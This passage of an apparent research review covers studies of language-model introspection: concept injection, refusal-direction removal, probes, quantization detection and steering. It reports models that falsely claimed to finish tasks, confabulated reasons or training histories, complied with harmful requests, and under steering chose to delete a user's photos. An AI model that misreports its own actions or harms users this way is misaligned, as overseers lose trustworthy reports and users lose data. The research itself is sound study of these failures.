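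The safety training was probably not meant to produce this effect. Of the 260 harmful instructions used to find the refusal direction, 97.7% contained no suggestion that an AI has human qualities. Most were requests for help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. However, the comparison before and after tuning covers only Llama, while the largest change in self-ratings occurred in Gemma-2-2B.

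### Recognising harm and describing themselves

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) altered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways. They fine-tuned copies on harmful answers, used reinforcement learning to reward other copies for harmful answers, and permanently removed the refusal direction from a third set. All the altered models scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness.

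The researchers then showed the models harmful requests and asked them to judge the requests instead of answering them. Like the original models, those trained by reinforcement learning still mostly rated the requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. So a model's correct judgement of a request is no evidence that the model will refuse it. Fine-tuning severely damaged these judgements, while removing the refusal direction damaged them somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

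Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. In a separate test, they measured how often the models accepted questions about things that do not exist.

| Alteration | Harmfulness after the reminder, Qwen / Llama | Accepted nonexistent things, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.8% / 16.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 4.1 / 2.5 | 96.8% / 98.3% |
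| Harmful reinforcement learning | 1.0 / 2.7 | 98.8% / 97.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | Moderate fall / larger fall | 75.5% / 12.5% |

They conclude that the reminder works much better after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning preserves the model's recognition of harm. The Qwen results support this, but the Llama results do not, since harmfulness fell by 2.4 points in the fine-tuned model and 2.3 points in the model trained by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Llama's fall may partly reflect a loss of ability, as its score on school maths dropped from 76.9% to 2.4%.

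The models trained by reinforcement learning also made false reports about their own actions, such as claiming to have completed tasks they had no tools for. Another 50 training steps that rewarded them for admitting their limits reduced how often they accepted nonexistent things, to 78.8% in Qwen and 2.0% in Llama. They remained almost as willing to comply with harmful requests, so training can make a model more honest about what it can do without making it much safer.

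The models' descriptions of themselves were less accurate than their judgements of requests. When asked whether it was more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests, Qwen answered no after reinforcement learning and after removal of the refusal direction. The fine-tuned Qwen did not answer directly. Llama answered yes after the same two alterations, but the unaltered Llama did too, so its answer was not evidence of self-knowledge. The altered Llama models also rated themselves as very likely to refuse harmful requests, apart from the fine-tuned one, which gave no rating.

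When asked, most of the Qwen models denied that later training had changed their behaviour. The altered Llama models gave unsupported accounts of harmless fine-tuning, while the original Llama model expressed uncertainty. Each answer is a single example, so it does not show how often the model would respond that way. The study also covers only two small models and did not repeat the training runs. Its fine-tuning used a learning rate 100 times that of the reinforcement learning, which could explain some of the extra damage from fine-tuning.

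A model may also fail to describe what it has done after an adversarial prompt. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used prompts that had jailbroken Llama-3.1-8B, then asked both the model and a separate decoder trained to read its activations what the assistant was thinking about. The decoder did better on average, but results varied widely between the three kinds of jailbreak. On one kind, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while the model did so less than 30% of the time. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not report. But they came from the prompt, so the decoder may have recognised the hidden request without the model having recognised it as harmful.

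### Less accurate or less constrained

Models may deny having minds because they were trained to. If so, an altered model that claims consciousness might be no less accurate than before, only less constrained. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured such denials in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. The models chose a creative writing task for their own enjoyment, completed it, and answered a survey about the experience. Their survey answers contained a denial in 18.0% of conversations.

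Denial rates differed greatly between companies. Qwen 3.5 models denied having preferences or experiences in 82–95% of conversations at both stages, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 5% when choosing the task to 85% in the survey. These differences suggest that how companies train their models affects the answers, although DeTure did not examine the training.

DeTure argues that models trained to deny their own states may become unreliable about other things, such as their intentions. The benchmark cannot show this, because it measures whether a model's reports are consistent with one another, not their accuracy. Nobody knows which reports about consciousness are true, so a model that never denies having experiences could be as inaccurate as one that always does.

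Separating accuracy from willingness to say yes requires a state that experimenters can switch on and off, so that they can measure both the detection rate and the false positive rate. The measure d′ combines the two:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose removing the refusal direction triples a model's detection rate. What this means depends on the false positives, as these invented figures show:

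| Invented case | Detection rate | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 2% | 1.2 |
| More willing to say yes, equally informed | 60% | 17% | 1.2 |
| Denials had hidden real knowledge | 60% | 2% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate | 60% | 50% | 0.3 |

Researchers have removed refusals before asking models about injected concepts, which allows this comparison. But nobody can determine the two rates for consciousness, so a rise in self-ratings like the one Kim and colleagues found is consistent with any of the altered cases.

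One indirect test would be to mix the questions about consciousness with self-descriptions that experimenters can check, such as whether the model can send an email or remember an earlier conversation. If removing refusals also increased false claims of this kind, the higher self-ratings would look more like a general loss of accuracy. Kabir and Tiganj found mixed evidence of such a loss. After they removed the refusal direction, Qwen accepted nonexistent things more often, but Llama did so slightly less often. Experimenters could also remove a random direction in the same way, which would show whether the change in self-ratings depends on refusals or could result from any disturbance of similar size.

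DeTure proposes testing the effect of the training more directly by fine-tuning models to deny consciousness, or to stop denying it, and then checking their unrelated self-reports. If training a model to deny consciousness also made its stated confidence or its predictions of its own behaviour less accurate, that would support the claim that trained denials damage self-reports more generally. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Kabir and Tiganj measured stated confidence, so it is unclear whether removing refusals changes its accuracy.

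## Asking models whether a concept was injected into their activations

Experimenters can check a model's reports of injected concepts, but not its claims to be conscious. Lindsey introduced this test on Claude models, and several groups have since repeated it on open models. Some models clearly answer differently on injected and ordinary trials, but researchers disagree about what the models are responding to.

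### One trial

Suppose the concept is "dust". Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about dust." and records its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Doing the same for many other words gives an average, and subtracting that average leaves a vector for dust:

v = h(dust) − average of h(other words)

A new conversation then begins with a prompt explaining that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, that half of the trials are controls, and that the model should report any injection it detects. The software adds 2v to the activations at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, starting just before the words "Trial 1" and continuing throughout the reply. In a control trial, the text is identical but the software adds nothing.

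When "dust" was injected, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that the idea of dust "feels artificially prominent in my processing". A second model graded the replies, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. This order requirement excludes replies in which the model inferred the answer from its own words. In one such reply, Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected nothing, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then changed its answer.

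Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 each met this standard in roughly 20% of trials. Lindsey chose the injection layer and strength that gave the best results, so the rates would probably be lower at a setting fixed in advance.

Two controls tested simpler explanations for these reports. In the first, injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. In the second, the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials, so it was not claiming them merely as an excuse to bring up the concept.

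Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, notes that the experiment used only a few prompts, and allows that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised. Lindsey also requires that the model represent the fact that it has a certain thought, rather than just being pushed to say a word. The experiment meets this requirement only indirectly. The model is first asked whether it detects an injected thought, because a push towards the word "dust" would not by itself produce the answer "yes".

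### A circuit that answers no by default

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts, 100 times each. The model reported an injection in about 38% of these trials and in none of the controls. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent replication.

Detection rates varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected "garlic" every time and 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, but it never detected 63 others, including "silk" and "mirrors". The zero false positive rate applies only to trials numbered 1 to 10. Some higher numbers led to false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples.

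The team traced the mechanism with transcoders, which are separately trained stand-ins for parts of a network that break the activity of those parts into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. They found "gate" features in the later layers that push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. "Evidence carrier" features, mostly just after the injection layer, respond to particular kinds of injected vector and become more active as the injection gets stronger. These features suppress the gates, and if the gates' activity falls far enough, the model stops answering "No".

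A simplified version of the circuit is

gate = max(0, b − Σ wᵢeᵢ)

where b is the gate's activity without an injection, eᵢ is the activity of evidence feature i, and wᵢ is how strongly that feature suppresses the gate. Suppose b is 10, and two features with weights of 2 respond to opposite directions. An injection that raises either feature to 4 lowers the gate to 2. The gate therefore falls whichever way the vector points, and the main gate in Gemma does behave roughly like this.

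To test the gates, the team reset the top gate features in injected runs to their uninjected levels, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. With those features still reset, the model named the concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%, when the team started its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". Giving uninjected runs the gate levels of injected ones produced false reports in up to 25.1% of trials.

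The evidence for the other half of the circuit is weaker. Removing all the evidence features that act on the main gate roughly doubled the gate's activity, as the account predicts. But there are hundreds of thousands of these features, and removing the strongest lowered detection only modestly.

### Which training produces detection

Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about as often in control trials (42.3%) as in injected ones (about 40%). To find out which stage of training enables a model to tell the two apart, Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published a copy of the model from each stage.

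The ability appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. DPO raises the probability of the better response, y_w, relative to the worse one, y_l, by minimising

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y_w)/p_ref(y_w)) − log(p(y_l)/p_ref(y_l))])

Here p_ref is the probability under the model before DPO, β controls how strongly the loss responds to a given change, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The team also trained its own copies of OLMo on 5,000 pairs to find out which part of the method was responsible.

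| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false positive rate, in points |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| After the developers' DPO | +9.8 |
| Supervised version, plus the team's DPO | +14.4 |
| The same, with better and worse shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same, with better and worse reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised version, plus more supervised training on the better responses | −13.5 |

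The model has to see the contrast between a better and a worse response, since seeing good responses alone did not help. The subject hardly matters. Pairs about maths or code alone also produced a positive difference, so OLMo did not need examples of introspection. (The negative values may come partly from the grading, which counted an incoherent reply as no detection. Injections make replies less coherent.)

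DPO may mainly give models a habit of answering no. OLMo's false positive rate was high after supervised fine-tuning and fell to about zero after DPO, and in Gemma the main gate's characteristic pattern was much weaker before post-training. But DPO does not explain everything, since the difference reached only 4.6 points when the team applied it to Gemma's base model, compared with 38.2 for Google's finished version.

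Post-training may also suppress some correct reports by teaching models to deny having thoughts. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which it both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. This comparison used strength 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. The original model detected about 38% at strength 4, so the gain over its best setting is roughly half as large. Removing a random direction generally brought no improvement, so the gain probably depends on which direction is removed. The effect was smaller in four other models, and at strength 2 it was negligible in OLMo.

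This result is hard to interpret because the original model's d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes injection trials from control trials, depends on its true false positive rate. The observed rate was zero, but the true rate could still be 1% or 0.1%. At 1%, the original's d′ is only 1.1, compared with 1.8 for the altered model, which would mean that removing refusals uncovered real knowledge. At 0.1%, the original's d′ is about 1.9, which would mean that the altered model is just more inclined to answer yes. Distinguishing these cases would take several thousand control trials.

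A fine-tuning experiment gives cleaner support for the idea that denials hide detection. The team trained five models on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred response claimed some functional counterpart to human feelings or thoughts, and the other response denied it. Detection rose in all five at strength 2, while false positives stayed near zero. Training on an emotional style of writing mostly increased false positives. (Training a model on the detection task itself raises detection much further.)

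### A general push towards yes

Injection may just make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked about an injection without having made one, the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO" was −3.96. The strongest injection in the earliest layer raised the difference by 3.19, but also raised it by 3.22 on questions like whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so a general shift toward "YES" explains the change on the injection question without introspection.

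The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* extended the comparison to 14 open models. On average, injection moved the detection question no further towards yes than it moved factual questions, but individual models differed widely in both directions. The detection question moved 4.14 logits further than factual questions in Qwen-1.7B and 2.83 logits less in Qwen-32B. The post proposes that injection makes models less certain of any confident answer. In several models, injection did push questions with an obvious "yes" answer, such as whether the Earth is round, towards no, but other models did not fit this pattern.

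The post also criticises Lindsey's control, which asks unrelated questions, because counting answers can miss a large shift in logits. Suppose an injection adds 4 to the yes logit minus the no logit. If this difference starts at −3, the probability of yes rises from 5% to 73%. If it starts at −10, as it might for a question about whether the Earth is flat, the probability only reaches 0.2%, and the control seems to show no effect.

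Macar and colleagues tested the simplest version of the objection, in which some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". They split the 500 concepts into those Gemma detected often and those it detected rarely, and found the direction that separated the two groups' averages. Then they swapped parts of the vectors between groups:

| Detection rate | Often-detected concepts | Rarely detected concepts |
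|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Swapped along the separating direction | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Swapped in everything else | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Both swaps had about the same effect. If one direction decided the answer, the first swap would have reversed the two rates and the second would have changed nothing. In another test, the team injected the difference between two concepts, A − B, and then its opposite, B − A. For pairs of often-detected concepts, the model detected both injections 23.3% of the time, whereas a single "yes" direction could produce detection in at most one case.

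These results rule out a single "yes" direction. They are less strong as evidence against the idea that injection weakens confident answers, because if it does, opposite vectors could both weaken a default "No". A more direct test would check whether injection also shuts off the gates when the model is asked whether the Earth is flat.

The best evidence on this point comes from larger models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, excluding incoherent replies, Qwen reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither gave a false positive, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 10%. Injection made these models less likely to answer yes to plain factual questions, whereas it made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to do so.

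Lederman and Mahowald then asked Qwen absurd questions in the same format as the detection question. With injection at one promising setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it said yes as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. So part of the effect is a bias towards yes that depends on the question's wording. At a few layers, Qwen still said yes more often about itself than on any of these controls.

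### Finding the injection

To avoid the yes/no problem, Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a vector into its activations for one of them, and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Given two sentences with injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the vector was injected in later layers. A bias towards answering yes cannot produce these results, so the model does have usable information about the injection, even though it failed the yes/no test.

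The location task did not allow the answer "nowhere". Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added that option in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a vector at one of ten token positions or at none, and kept the text identical. They took the model's answer from its first output token, so no second model had to grade it.

| Model | Found the right position | Answered "none" correctly |
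|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These averages over six ways of labelling the positions are inflated, because the team kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier tests. They also hide some very poor results, such as Llama reporting an injection in 26 of 30 trials where nothing was injected when shuffled digits marked the positions.

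Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions. One group influences whether the model reports an injection at all, and the other helps select the position it names. The researchers set the first group's outputs to those from an injection at one position, and the second group's to those from an injection at another. The models then named the position used for the second group about 38–40% of the time, and the one used for the first group 3–5% of the time. Zou's and Macar's teams both use the word "gate", but for different components.

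### Naming the concept

Naming the injected concept is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than detecting the injection. Injecting the vector for "dust" makes a model more likely to write "dust", so a model that has already said yes can name the right concept without any self-knowledge. The blog post calls this concept leakage and tested for it by, for example, injecting "masquerades" while asking about a thought of "oceans". None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say yes when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one.

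Lederman and Mahowald found that 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and the other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words. If a model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to it, as "sea" is to "ocean". Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while its right ones came 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer, as if the continuing injection needed time to overcome the default guess.

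In another test, the injection stopped just before the reply began. Qwen detected injections almost as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. For injections in the earlier layers, stopping made no significant difference. These results don't establish that naming the concept is a form of self-knowledge, because traces of the injection remain in the stored activations for the prompt and could still influence the reply.

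Macar and colleagues likewise found that detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on largely different parts of the network. Both teams conclude that models really do detect the injection. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it was, much as people often invent reasons for their own behaviour.

### Privileged access

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the design of injection experiments tests privileged access, since injected and control trials use the same text. They object that the model may be reacting to any unusual state, not specifically to a change in its activations.

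Their test adds a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but the researchers don't alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported an injection on gaslight trials too. That comparison is a little unfair, because the models could otherwise answer only that nothing had happened. When the researchers added the option of a manipulated prompt, Llama still performed near chance and favoured the answer that someone had altered its activations. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B passed the two-option test but also failed the three-option one.

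Singh and colleagues do find privileged access missing from another kind of experiment, which Ji-An and colleagues introduced in 2025. The experiment gives a model sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then asks it to label new sentences. For one set of labels, a simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well as the model, whose success had looked like introspection. For another set, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label once the labels no longer matched the sentences' meaning.

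They also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector became too long, and it would often be right without representing anything about itself. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and does not simply translate it into words. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean. The three-option result matters under either definition, because a model that confuses an odd prompt with altered activations will raise false alarms.

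### Random noise

Models are much worse at noticing changes that carry no meaning. Lindsey injected random vectors into Opus 4.1, each the same length as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength. The model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. When Zou and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random ones of the same length, their models located the random vectors less often than chance. Detection therefore depends on more than the size of the change.

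These results make it seem less likely that a model could report its own quantization, since rounding affects a model's choices much as random noise does. The evidence is indirect, because these experiments made one large change at a single layer, while quantization makes small changes throughout the network.

### Self-correction under steering

Sometimes a steered model interrupts itself without being asked about its state. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

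Llama 3.3 70B restarted in this way in 7.4% of its replies, and the new attempt was better than the first in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, did this less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

Most of this self-correction is probably not introspection. When given an off-topic opening, the unsteered model corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with only 2–3% for the steered model. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a correction, and steering makes one less likely. The improvement after a correction is harder to explain. Under the same steering, text that followed a natural correction improved about twice as much as text that followed an on-topic opening of equal length, so something besides the recent words seems to help the model stay on topic.

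The team also found 26 internal features associated with self-correction. Switching them off cut the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%, although the instruction may simply have made phrases like "wait" more likely.

### Ordinary states

Reliable detection of injected concepts would show that a model's internal state can affect its report without first affecting its text. It would not show that the model can report its ordinary beliefs, goals or doubts, because the proposed mechanisms respond to activity that does not fit the context, and ordinary beliefs usually do fit. A model that had been pursuing a hidden goal all along might have nothing unusual to detect.

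Some injected concepts influence a model's answer without the model reporting an injection. With "irony" injected, Gemma denied detecting anything but complained that the question made it feel "like a character in a philosophical joke". A denial is therefore poor evidence that nobody has altered the model.

The models also usually need a prompt that explains what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, it answered yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 replies under injection suggested awareness of the injected concept. Gemma and Qwen3-235B also detected fewer injections and gave more false positives without the explanation.

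Lindsey also tested reports about a more ordinary state, whether the model had intended to say a word. The experimenters prefilled the model's response with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, which was correct. When they injected "bread" into the activations before the prefilled word, the model more often claimed it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the prefilled word had no such effect, so the model's answer apparently depended on its earlier activations, and altering those had made the answer false.

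## Comparing what a model reports with what a probe can read

When a model fails to report an alteration, the activations that produce its answer may contain no usable information about the change, or they may contain information that doesn't affect the answer. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking the altered model about the change and training a linear probe to detect the same change from its activations. If the probe succeeds where the report fails, the information was present but unreported. Researchers have used this comparison to test whether a model can tell that its own weights are quantized.

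### How the comparison works

A linear probe multiplies an activation vector h by a set of learned weights w and adds a constant b:

reading = w·h + b

The probe classifies the model as altered if the reading is positive. The experimenter trains the probe on labelled examples and must test it on new ones, because an activation vector holds thousands of numbers, and a classifier with that many weights can fit even random labels on a few hundred examples. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, therefore retrained each main probe 200 times on shuffled labels and found that none matched the original's accuracy on new examples.

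Ferrara's design also compares the model's reports with three controls. One is the sham run, a control trial in which the experimenter alters nothing.

Another control adds a random vector to the activations, scaled to disrupt the output as much as the real alteration does. Ferrara measures disruption by how far next-token probabilities move from their usual values. If a model reports both changes equally often, it may be detecting general disruption rather than the particular change. Matching only the vectors' lengths is a weaker control, since a random vector usually disrupts the output less than a meaningful one of the same length.

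The text-only observer is an unaltered model that sees only the visible text. Whatever it can work out from that text requires no privileged access.

A probe has an easier task than the model, particularly at the layer where the experimenter adds the vector. As in the earlier calculation for the accuracy probe, adding αv shifts every reading by the same amount, α(w·v), where w is the probe's weight vector. Training finds a w that makes this shift large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts. If the shift is four standard deviations of that variation, a threshold halfway between the two groups classifies about 98% of cases correctly. High accuracy at that layer may therefore show only that the added vector was large. A probe that still works at later layers, or at the position where the model begins its answer, is more informative.

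### Whether a model can tell that it is quantized

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked four models with 8 to 32 billion weights about their own quantization. (Anosognosia is a condition in which people with brain damage do not recognise their own impairment.) The team compared each 16-bit model with 8-bit and 4-bit copies quantized with GPTQ, AWQ and simple rounding. They asked whether anyone had modified the model internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether the weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. They used 240 versions of each question to even out the effects of wording and the order of the options.

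The 8-bit copies answered much as the originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B barely changed, and answers varied widely between quantization methods. Some 4-bit copies had also lost much of their ability. Simple rounding to 4 bits cut Qwen3-32B's score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark from 69.1% to 25.8%. Izawa and colleagues think such damage is more likely than self-knowledge to have caused the changed answers. Showing the models one of their own answers before asking did not consistently help.

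The activations, however, differed clearly. The team gave identical prompts to the 16-bit model and its two GPTQ copies and trained a probe to distinguish the three. The probe performed at chance before the first quantized layer. Immediately after that layer, its accuracy on the last token of the prompt was nearly 100%, and it stayed above 80% through the final layers. A similar probe could barely identify which copy had written a piece of text.

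| Distinguishing 16, 8 and 4 bits (chance is 33%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the last prompt token, early layers | Nearly 100% |
| Probe on an unquantized model reading one answer | Just under 40% |
| Model trained to classify one answer | 35–39% |
| Model trained to compare answers from all three copies | 61–63% |
| Model with a trained adapter, same quantization method | 100% |

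The difference between text and activations is less surprising than it looks. Quantization changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + E, where E is the rounding error, so for an input x the layer computes

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

E is the same for every prompt, so if the inputs at some position have an average m, every output there includes the same shift, Em, which a linear probe can learn to recognise. The shift may be far too small to change most of the words the model writes. On this account, the probe learns to recognise three particular copies of a model, without necessarily learning anything that quantized models have in common.

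The adapter experiment supports this reading. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. Izawa and colleagues attached the same adapter to all three copies and trained it to give the correct bit-width. The prompts were identical, so the answer could come only from differences inside the models. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, even on question wordings left out of training. When they instead used three identical 16-bit models with different labels, accuracy stayed at chance.

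The adapter failed on copies made with other methods, always classifying 8-bit copies made with AWQ or simple rounding as 16-bit. Its accuracy also dropped steeply when the team kept GPTQ but changed the group size, the number of weights that share a rounding step. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. A different method or group size changes E in the equation above, so the extra amount Em points in a new direction that the adapter has not learned.

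The adapter's results also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the models were quantized, without asking for the bit-width, "yes" answers were more common after training for the 8-bit and 4-bit copies, but also for the 16-bit originals. An operator who has quantized a model already knows the method. It would be more useful to detect a change that someone else made by an unknown method, but the adapter fails to do this.

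The models had to answer immediately, so the study does not show whether reasoning first would have helped. It also did not include models with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Reports at chance in eight models

Ferrara applied the comparison to temporary changes in activations, testing eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights on questions from 12 benchmarks. In the main test, Ferrara altered the activations at one layer and, before the model answered the benchmark question, asked it whether anything had changed. None of the models reported the intended alteration reliably more often than a sham one.

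Ferrara probed two models and could detect the alteration at that layer with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. At later layers, the probes made no errors on 48 test examples, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes. The copy correctly identified 100 runs with alterations that were not in its training and 100 sham runs. The questions and scoring could therefore register a correct report when a model gave one.

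Ferrara summarises the failure with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing, and calculates that any advantage over guessing is below 0.0015. This figure comes only from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The other six models each gave only 10 to 88 usable pairs of altered and sham runs, too few for a similarly tight limit. The precision also comes from asking the same question thousands of times and nearly always getting the same answer. In the eight-model test, Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change in altered or sham runs, while Mistral reported one in 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of sham runs. Another wording of the question might have drawn out more information.

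GLM-4-9B and Phi-4 reported random perturbations more often than the intended alteration. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 4 of 88 sham runs, 6 of 90 runs with the intended alteration, and 38% of runs with a random perturbation. Comparing the random-perturbation runs with the sham runs gives a d′ of about 1.4, which is far above chance. Phi-4 reported random perturbations about twice as often as the intended alteration. Ferrara attributes this to general disruption, which is plausible because the random vectors for these models were matched for length but not for their effect on the output. Even so, these models did respond to some changes in their activations. In the previous section's injection experiments, by contrast, random vectors were harder to detect than concepts.

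Only Qwen2.5-7B had a random control that closely matched the disruption from the intended alteration. Mistral's random vector was about 40% more disruptive than the intended alteration. The text-only observer was also weak in the main test, because the altered model had not yet written anything and the observer was given only the benchmark question.

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence gave some indication of whether the model had been altered, although its answers did not. It always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 62% when Ferrara had altered it and 86% in sham runs, where nothing was altered. Confidence distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the strongest result among eight models, so some of it may be luck. The drop in confidence could also be a reaction to disruption, because the comparison is with sham runs rather than the matched random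 perturbation.

### An injected pain direction

Most of those alterations had no obvious name, which may have made them harder to report. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, repeated the test with a pain direction, which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found by comparing sentences about pain with sentences about fear, sadness and other states. The name refers to the sentences about pain and does not imply that the models feel it.

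Ferrara added the direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, then asked the model what had changed. The model chose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing. The added vector was 0.3 to 1.5 times the average length of the activations at that layer. For each answer, Ferrara asked the final question once with the steering restored on the earlier text and once with the same text but no steering. Any difference between the two reports would have to come from the internal change.

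Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials. Half of these trials used an adapter that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the model denying feelings. Without the adapter, the model reported that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports, including when it was steered with sadness, fear or random directions. A probe at the position where the report begins still separated pain from sadness with at least 99.6% accuracy, compared with 62–69% for a probe that used only the altered text. Smaller Llama and Qwen models showed much the same pattern.

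In these trials, Ferrara switched the steering off for the question and the report, so the model was describing its earlier state. In a further test, Ferrara left the steering on throughout. At roughly the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, Qwen2.5-32B still never named pain. At the highest strength, it named pain in 2.2% of reports without the adapter and 3.9% with it, but many of these reports no longer answered the question properly. Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 37.8% of its reports at that strength. It also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else, so its reports are weak evidence of how it assessed its own state.

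The scoring may be too strict about the word "pain". When Llama-3.1-8B completed the phrase "I feel:" under this steering, it often used words like "guilty" and "ashamed", but none of the 160 completions in this check contained a word for physical pain. A model that reported feeling worthless might describe the effect quite well and still be marked wrong. Qwen2.5-32B always answered that nothing had changed, and this is therefore better evidence of a reporting failure than its inability to choose the right label.

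The models' writing also revealed more than the text-only comparison indicated. Ferrara asked an unsteered model to judge the steered answers as someone else's writing. At the highest steering strength, it identified pain in 15–79% of them, depending on the model. The unsteered model could sometimes recognise an effect that the steered model did not report.

The steering also affected decisions. Ferrara described two buttons to Qwen2.5-32B and asked it to press one. These are the percentages of trials in which the model without the adapter chose to delete a user's photographs:

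| Alternative button | No steering | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on a desk lamp | 0.0% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 3.2% | 22.5% |
| Does nothing | 0.0% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 2.0% | 18.8% |

The pain direction had a distinctive effect when the alternative was a lamp, but not when the alternative did nothing. Button order also mattered greatly. In a related test, the harmful button offered relief but deleted the user's files. The steered model pressed it in 67.3% of trials when its description came first and 9.4% when it came second, so much of the change in that test was a preference for the first option. The model never named pain after a harmful choice in this set of tests.

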